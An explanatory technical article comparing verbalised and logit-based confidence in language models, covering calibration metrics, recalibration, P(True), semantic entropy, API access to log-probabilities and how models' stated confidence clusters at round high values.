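# Verbalised and logit-based confidence in language models: what each measures and which is better calibrated

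## What is a confidence score, and when is it well calibrated?

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies an answer and is meant to give the probability that the answer is right. There are two common ways to get one from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A user can ask the model how sure it is, and the probability it writes in reply is its verbalised confidence. Or a program can compute a score from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, or pieces of text, that make up the answer. This score is called token-probability confidence or logit-based confidence.

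Verbalised and logit-based confidence can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a user asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened. The model writes "1869" and, when asked how sure it is, writes "95%", but its internal probability for "1869" was only 0.6. The user can reasonably copy the date into an essay if 95% is the right figure, but she should look it up if 60% is right. The difference also matters for a system that may abstain, withholding an answer and passing the question to a person or a stronger model. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would show the answer if it used the stated confidence and withhold it if it used the internal probability.

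Users and systems often have access to different confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and downstream software see only the generated text, whereas some abstaining systems have direct access to the token probabilities. We need a way to grade confidence scores to test whether those stated in the text or those computed from token probabilities are more trustworthy.

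### Where the probabilities come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and different models cut the same word up differently. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

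$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. For example, if there are only two tokens and their logits differ by 2.94, their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely token. Most people know temperature as a setting for how varied a model's text should be, but it can also be used to correct confidence scores.

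What a language model's probabilities describe depends on how it was trained. A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token. Its probabilities describe how text tends to continue, which is not quite the same as what is true. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer after the word "Answer:" and then explains the mistake. A base model that reproduces this pattern will sometimes produce a wrong answer even though it is predicting text exactly as it was trained to.

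Post-training is the training that makes a base model follow instructions. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to written instructions, and continues with preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a maths answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. These stages usually reward good answers rather than accurate probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-training tends to hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

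### Calibration and discrimination

A score is well calibrated when it matches the frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: 80 of them should be right. Formally, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so we can't tell from the Suez Canal answer alone whether 95% was well calibrated. It also depends on which answers are in the collection. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) show in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a score with no calibration error on a whole test set can be badly calibrated on one topic or level of difficulty within it. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

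Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. A score that gave 0.31 to every right answer and 0.30 to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be useless as a probability.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

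$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Lower values are better and zero is perfect, though the value depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

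$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always giving a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into three terms: calibration, resolution (how far accuracy varies between answers with different confidence), and uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy.

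AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the acceptance threshold moves through the range of the score (*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, 2025).

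An accuracy-rejection curve gives a more direct picture of a system that may abstain. It plots a classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps against the share it rejects, with the least confident cases rejected first, so the left end of the curve is ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) uses these curves for gene-expression data, where it is safer to leave a patient's sample unclassified than to classify it with little confidence. In one of its simulations, a support vector machine beat a random forest by about 87% to 85% when both had to classify every case, but the random forest did better when half the cases were rejected. Nadeem and colleagues concluded that a ranking of classifiers without rejection does not carry over to a setting with it.

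The area under the curve summarises it in a single number. A more accurate model gets a larger area even if its confidence score is uninformative, so *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, reports the area alongside accuracy to show what the score adds. *CUSP* (2026) cautions that the area is an offline measure and that a good area does not by itself demonstrate a working abstention policy, which has to set a threshold before the questions arrive.

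### Ten answers, graded

A model might give ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. Four of the 0.9 answers and two of the 0.6 answers are right, so overall accuracy is 0.6.

In the upper group, confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. In the lower group, confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. The model is overconfident in both groups.

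For the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten terms sum to 2.25, so the Brier score, their mean, is 0.225.

To compute AUROC, we pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 2, and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

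Replacing all ten scores with a constant 0.6 puts every answer in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so ECE falls to 0, its best possible value. But the constant cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. With the original scores, an abstaining system that discards the less confident half of the answers raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%. With the constant, it has no basis for choosing which answers to discard, so its accuracy stays at 60% on average.

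The Brier score does rank the two correctly, though by a small margin, 0.225 against 0.24, and its three-part split shows why. The uncertainty term is the same for both, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the original, miscalibration adds 0.025 to this and resolution subtracts 0.04, while both of those terms are zero for the constant.

So a low ECE alone does not make a score useful. Matta and colleagues show this with the same kind of constant score, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score for this reason. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with a reward that included the Brier score of its verbalised confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model still stated only a few high values, and training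 had mostly shifted it from some of these to others, which was enough to bring its average confidence close to its accuracy.

ECE has another weakness when used to compare different models. If two models both write "95%" after every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.05, even though neither model's confidence scores help identify its wrong answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across mainstream model families, so more accurate models tend to look better calibrated partly because they are more accurate. This problem mostly disappears when comparing veralised and token-probability confidence on the same answers from the same model, because accuracy is then identical.

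### Recalibration

Recalibration can often correct overconfidence as consistent as that in the ten answers. It uses examples with known correct answers to fit a mapping from raw scores to better calibrated ones, without changing the model itself.

Temperature scaling, the simplest version, divides all the logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax, using the $T$ that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels in the checked examples. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, their logits differ by 2.94. At $T = 2.5$ the difference shrinks to 1.18, and the softmax then gives the first option about 0.76. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the same result can be computed from the probabilities alone, by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1.

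$$\frac{0.95^{0.4}}{0.95^{0.4} + 0.05^{0.4}} \approx 0.76$$

The option with the largest probability stays the same at any temperature, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues used the method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% on a set of 100 object classes. They found that one parameter often did better than methods with many, which overfit the checked examples. Mattei and Loureiro warn that if the sample is small and the model happens to get every checked example right, the fitted temperature goes to zero and the "corrected" confidence goes to 1.

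The ten answers show where temperature runs out. Treat each confidence as a two-option probability, right or wrong. The best-fitting temperature is about 1.8; it moves 0.9 to 0.77 and 0.6 to 0.56, and ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.09. It can do little more than that, because a temperature pulls scores towards 0.5 and never across it, and the answers at 0.6 were right only 40% of the time. Platt scaling, an older method that multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, has no such limit. Here it is enough to subtract 0.81 from both logits, and the scores become exactly 0.8 and 0.4. ECE is then 0 and the Brier score 0.20. (Fitting and grading on the same ten answers makes both methods look better than they would on new questions.)

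AUROC is 0.71 before and after either correction. With two options, changing the temperature changes the confidence scores but not their order, so it can repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. *EpiCaR* describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature in general, but with three or more options the order can change. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 on one question, and 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 on another. The top answer to the first question has the higher confidence. At $T = 2$, the top probabilities become 0.47 and 0.52, so the top answer to the second question has the higher confidence.

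## How is confidence read from token probabilities, and what does it measure?

A language model's softmax assigns a probability to each token before the model writes it, so getting a confidence score takes almost no extra computation. This is simple when the answer is a single token, but most answers have several tokens, and most facts can be stated in more than one way. Methods for computing confidence from token probabilities differ mainly in how they handle these two complications.

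### Option letters

In a multiple-choice test, the program gives the model a question, options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". It then takes the logits of the four letter tokens and applies the softmax to those four alone:

$$\text{conf}(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}}$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, use this score for eight classification tasks. Suppose the softmax over the whole vocabulary gives A 0.48, B 0.12, C 0.12 and D 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.80, so the score for A is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. This is the probability that the model writes A, given that it writes one of the four letters.

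The four scores add up to 1 even if every option is wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely even after seeing five solved examples. With ordinary lettered options, the same model was well calibrated on a wide range of tests. It was a base model, and post-training can change this result.

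### Answers of several tokens

For a longer answer, the natural score is the probability of the whole string. The program multiplies the probabilities of the answer's $L$ tokens, each computed given the context $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and fifty give 0.08, although the model was equally sure of every token. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean instead, which is the length-normalised score:

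$$p(a \mid x)^{1/L} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\right)$$

For the two-token answer this gives $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalisation as assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is true of some tasks and false of others. In their experiments, normalising made a large difference on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test with answers of varied length, and none on TriviaQA, a trivia test whose answers are mostly a word or a short phrase. Kadavath and colleagues also averaged over tokens when they used the probability of an answer to predict whether it was right. Harder programming problems need longer solutions, so summing over tokens would have mixed up length with uncertainty.

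The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is not itself a probability. Suppose the first token has probability 0.9 and the second can be either of two tokens, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.36 and 0.54, which add up to 0.9, the probability of the first token. The geometric means are 0.60 and 0.73, which add up to 1.33, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive answers cannot total more than 1. Length-normalised scores may still rank answers well, but there is no reason in advance to expect 60% of answers that score 0.6 to be right.

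Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and suppose each word is one token, with "Sydney" at 0.4 and the other five at 0.99. The product is 0.38, but the geometric mean is 0.85. If the model had written just "Sydney", also at 0.4, both scores would have been 0.4. The measured confidence therefore depends on which tokens count as the answer, even in multiple choice, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, multiply only the probabilities of the final answer's tokens. Any reasoning the model wrote beforehand stays in the context but is left out of the product.

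The first-token probability avoids the length problem by ignoring everything after the first token. This works if the first token determines the answer. But if a model splits "1869" into "186" and "9", the first token is the same for every year from 1860 to 1869. If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the first-token score is 0.9, but the probability of the full year is 0.36. If the answer opens with "The" or "It's", the first token's probability has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

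### The probability of a string and the probability of being right

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1, writes that exact string in that context, and it can change with the context. It equals the probability that the answer is right only if the model's probabilities match the frequency of correct answers and each answer can be written as only one string. The first condition can fail because a base model learns to predict text, including the mistakes in it.

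The second condition fails whenever an answer has several wordings. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France, and the same thing can happen with Australia. Suppose a model can give three answers:

| Answer | Probability of the string | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | Canberra | 0.85 |
| It's Canberra | 0.25 | Canberra | 0.85 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | Sydney | 0.15 |

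The string "Canberra" has a probability of 0.60, but the model names Canberra 85% of the time. If it is right on 85% of questions like this one, the string's probability understates its accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the ECE counts this as miscalibration. The better number is the sum over all the strings $s$ that share a meaning $c$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

No program can list every possible wording of an answer, so the sum of their probabilities has to be estimated. Kuhn and colleagues therefore consider the Brier score unsuitable for free-form answers, and evaluate their scores with AUROC.

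Lettered options keep probability from being split between different wordings of the same answer, because the model sees the options before it answers and each has a single one-token label. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and say they would not expect calibrated probabilities if it could not see the choices first. Calibration was worse when they listed the options without letters, so that the model had to write out its choice in full.

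Adding up the probabilities of different wordings does not help when a question has many right answers with different meanings. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that chose evenly among the 74 correct answers would always be right, but would give each one a probability of only 0.014. Similarly, on the programming problems in HumanEval, larger models solved harder problems but often wrote varied correct programs, and the spread of their answers became a worse guide to which problems they could solve.

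### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues' alternative was to turn the model's answer into a multiple-choice question. The program samples an answer, then shows the model the question again with this proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability of the token for "True":

$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"True"} \mid x, a, \text{judging prompt})$$

P(True) combines the two kinds of confidence. The model is asked whether its answer is true, as it might be for verbalised confidence, but the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". Different wordings of the same answer no longer split the probability between them, so "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra" can both score near 1.

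The researchers tested it on trivia, missing words in stories, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming, with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They compared several versions:

- In the version they call zero-shot, the prompt contains six handwritten examples but none from the test itself. The 52-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated, with typical answers close to 0.5.
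- In the few-shot version, the prompt contains up to 20 judged examples from the same test. This mainly improved calibration and did less for AUROC.
- In the many-samples version, the model sees five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. This clearly improved its judgments on short-answer tasks but helped less with maths word problems and programs.

Combining the 20-example prompt with the extra samples gave the best Brier score on every task. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more accurate than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

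Language models have difficulty judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that samples from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model judged them. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

Later results for P(True) are mixed. Wang, Ma and Liu compared it with the product of answer-token probabilities on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.73 and the product 0.59 on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions that require combining facts. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, the product did better, with 0.74 to P(True)'s 0.54. A 30-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal, with smaller gaps. Both scores were badly overconfident on HotpotQA, where the smaller model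 answered 30% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.49 with P(True) and 0.65 with the product.

### Sampling and semantic entropy

Sampling agreement estimates the probability of a meaning more directly. The program submits the same question to the model several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The confidence score is the share of answers in the largest group, or in the group containing the answer the program will show. In the Australian example, about 17 of 20 sampled answers would name Canberra, whatever their wording, so the score would be about 0.85.

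The estimate is rough when there are few samples. With ten, the score can only move in steps of 0.1, and for a true probability of 0.85 its standard error is about 0.11. A lower sampling temperature also raises the score, because it makes the answers agree more often.

Semantic entropy uses the same groups but measures how widely the probability is spread over all of them:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

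Semantic entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread across more meanings. In the Australian example, the entropy of the three strings is 0.94 and the entropy of the two meanings is 0.42. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes ordinary entropy as mixing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. Semantic entropy removes much of the uncertainty about phrasing. It is not a probability of being right, so it must be converted to one before its ECE can be computed. Zhang and colleagues therefore check only whether it rises and falls with the model's stated confidence.

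Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers using a smaller language model trained to detect entailment, putting two answers together if each implied the other in the context of the question. On 300 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, this model was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA. Kuhn and colleagues then added up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. With ten samples per question from a 30-billion-parameter base model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings did nearly as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but only reached 0.66 on CoQA.

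Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a larger test on chat and instruction-tuned models, covering 30 combinations of model and question set, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning, even though P(True) had solved examples in its prompt and semantic entropy used no labelled data. A version that replaces the token probabilities with the share of samples in each group performed about as well, so a program that sees only text can still use the method.

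Both sampling methods miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, but does not help when a model's outputs are systematically wrong.

The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both were right. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a human's groupings with those produced by a general language model, an entailment model and a method based on embeddings, which represent each answer as a point in space. Scores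 on three measures of agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and no method was consistently best. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups answers by their distance in such a space, so it needs no entailment model.

The main drawback is the extra computation. With ten samples, the model must write ten answers instead of one, and sorting them can take up to 45 pairwise comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues found that the comparisons took little compute relative to the sampling, because the entailment model is small and most answers fall into a few groups. Long answers need much more computation. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim might answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal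 activations, which is meant to avoid repeated sampling but requires access to the model itself.

### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits. Users of a commercial model get only what the provider's interface returns, usually as log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities).

OpenAI's interface lets users request up to 20 alternatives at each token. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on its developer forum, a user posted a working request for all 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. But OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page, lists 23 October 2026 as that model's shutdown date. The page also warns that support for parameters varies between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

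In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of each token they wrote. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three gave a server error when the user asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. The original GPT-5 series was expected to return an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. These results come from users' tests, not official documentation, and do not cover the GPT-6 models.

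Google's Gemini models have an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through it. A reply confirmed that the OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them, but did not cover Google's own interface.

The scores a program can compute depend on how many alternative tokens the interface returns. The product, the geometric mean and the first-token score need only the log-probabilities of the written tokens. The softmax over option letters also needs the log-probabilities of the letters the model did not write. P(True) needs the probability of "True" even when the model writes "False"; without it, the program has to assume that all the remaining probability went to "True". If the interface returns only text,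 a program can still compute sampling agreement and the count-based version of semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues used count-based semantic entropy for GPT-4, which did not return token probabilities at the time of their experiments.

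## How is a model asked for its confidence, and what does the stated number measure?

A program that has access only to a model's text can still ask the model to state its confidence. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to each answer, but the stated number depends on how the program asks.

### Prompt designs

The simplest method is to ask for an answer and a probability in one reply. The prompt might read, "Give your best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is right. What year did the Suez Canal open?" If the model replies "Guess: 1869. Probability: 0.95", its confidence score is 0.95. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with several others on chat models including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

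In a two-turn design, the first message requests only the answer, and a follow-up message requests the probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate call to the model for the second request. Its prompt requests an integer from 0 to 100 and defines 0 as almost no chance of being right, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as total certainty. The extra turn takes more compute, but the request for confidence cannot change the answer, because the model has already given it.

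When a model gives its answer and its confidence in a single reply, the wording of the confidence request can greatly change the answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 TriviaQA questions to seven small open models. With a prompt that asked for an answer and a percentage, five of them were right on 59% to 76% of the questions. With a prompt that asked for one of ten confidence phrases, those five were right on only 0.2% to 4.2%. The second prompt told the models to rate "the answer above" when there was none, which may explain much of the drop. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a similar ten-phrase scale in a separate pass, with the model's earlier answer included in the prompt.

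Another design asks the model for several guesses, with a probability for each. For the canal, a model might offer 1869 at 0.7, 1859 at 0.2 and 1871 at 0.05, and the program would keep 1869 as the answer and 0.7 as the confidence. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. In their tests, it often improved the calibration of models as well.

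The model can also choose a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". A phrase needs a number before anyone can compute its ECE, and Tian and colleagues tried two ways of supplying one:

- They used a survey on social media in which 123 people gave the probability that each phrase suggested to them.
- They measured how often the model was right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions. If its "Almost certain" answers were right 78% of the time there, the phrase would count as 0.78 from then on. A phrase that never came up kept its survey value.

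The survey values roughly match what a human reader would take the phrase to mean. The accuracy method is a form of recalibration that uses labelled answers to correct overconfidence the survey values leave in place. A low ECE from the accuracy method is therefore not evidence that the model used the phrases in their ordinary sense.

### The stated number is generated text

A model writes its confidence the same way it writes the rest of its reply, choosing each token from a softmax distribution over its vocabulary. After "Probability: 0.", each digit has some probability of coming next, but the reply shows only the chosen digit. The confidence a model states is different from the probability that it will state that value. For example, a model could have a 0.99 probability of writing "50%".

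Two samples can give different confidence scores for the same answer. If a model writes 100% in one sample and 95% in another, these cannot both be its probability of being right. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes its most likely number, so the score looks stable even though other numbers still have some probability.

A model's stated confidences need not follow the rules of probability. The softmax makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, but it doesn't constrain the numbers those tokens spell out. A model can state 90% confidence that Australia's capital is Canberra in one conversation and 30% that it is Sydney in another, which adds up to 120% even though Australia has only one capital.

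Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked models' stated probabilities against identities that any consistent set of probabilities must satisfy. The stated probabilities often violated these identities, with systematic errors like those in human judgments. Repeated answers about the same event varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale.

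Newer models avoid some of these errors. An event cannot be less likely than the combination of that event with another one. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested this rule on 50 English items, and Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it, while Mistral Large broke it on 10%. But on questions that varied a dose, 28% to 33% of the probabilities from each of the five models tested moved in the wrong direction.

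*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. The most coherent model was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. When a model was persistently incoherent on an item, its probability also tended to be far from the truth. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) found something similar using P(True) instead of a written number. Qwen3-8B judged ten candidate claims for each question, and the total probability it gave them tended to be higher when its own answer was wrong.

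Token probabilities can break the same rules when they come from separate prompts. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the violation was 0.122 with stated probabilities and 0.293 with first-token probabilities, so the stated probabilities were more coherent. This test does not measure calibration, however, and a model that stated 50% for every statement and every negation would pass it perfectly while giving users no information about which was true.

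### Stated values bunch at a few high numbers

Models asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 use few of the 101 possible values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence on this scale. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (maths word problems) and TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions). Each model used between 15 and 28 distinct values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies.

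The confidence values the models gave most often were too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly. GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other number, and 85% of those answers were correct.

Small models' stated confidence clusters even more at the high end. The seven in Cacioli's study stated 95% or more in 92% of their replies on average, and two never stated less than 50%. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of TriviaQA questions and answered 57% of them correctly. Its AUROC was 0.55, close to chance.

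Models still give mostly round numbers when the scale has unusual endpoints. Dai and Wang asked for confidence from 0 to 73, where only 15 of the 74 possible values are multiples of five, and 71% to 83% of replies were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was 58% to 68%, and 9% to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. Sampling at a temperature of 1 made little difference, and 88% of GPT-5.2's values on MMLU were still multiples of five on the ordinary 0–100 scale.

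The same preference appears in the token probabilities. When Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B were about to write a value from 0 to 100, multiples of five had 92% to 94% of the probability among the most likely tokens. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because these are common in their training text. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not check it against any training text.

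### Changing the scale and the wording

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They used a ratio called metacognitive efficiency to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio is 1 when confidence captures all the available information. For every model, it was higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale (0.95 versus 0.92 for GPT-5.2, and 0.89 versus 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick). The 0–5 scale gave the lowest ratios.

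This recommendation should be treated with caution. ECE also fell on the 0–20 scale, but the improvement nearly vanished with a different choice of bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. When most scores sit on two or three values, ECE depends heavily on which side of a bin's edge those values fall.

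Some of the discrimination results are also hard to reconcile. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model was right 79% of the time when it stated a confidence of 100 and 78% of the time overall, so its most common score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even if its remaining scores had ranked the other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6.

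Raising the bottom of the scale, so that 60 meant no confidence at all and 100 meant absolute certainty, made the models' stated confidence less informative. The models did not spread their replies over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's values covered just 3% of that range, or little more than one point. GPT-5.2's metacognitive efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, varied the wording as well as the scale, with 17 prompts, 11 models and 10 question sets. What helped depended on the size of the model:

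- For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best change was to ask for the "probability that your answer is correct" instead of a "confidence score". Worked examples and requests for several guesses made the scores less reliable.
- For larger models, the best prompt combined the word "probability" with a description of possible sources of uncertainty and five worked examples. It brought their average ECE down to about 0.07.

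Examples in a prompt can also distort the scores. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, often copied a confidence value from one of the examples, so Yang and colleagues discarded any reply that repeated one. Even without examples, this model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy. The other models did better. However, their confidence stayed high on every question set, while average accuracy ranged from about 50% on the hardest set to 90% on the easiest.

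These models were from 2024, and later ones may be less sensitive to wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asked for confidence on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 10, and alternated between the words "probability" and "confidence". Larger models' scores varied less between prompts.

### Ties and the accuracy-rejection curve

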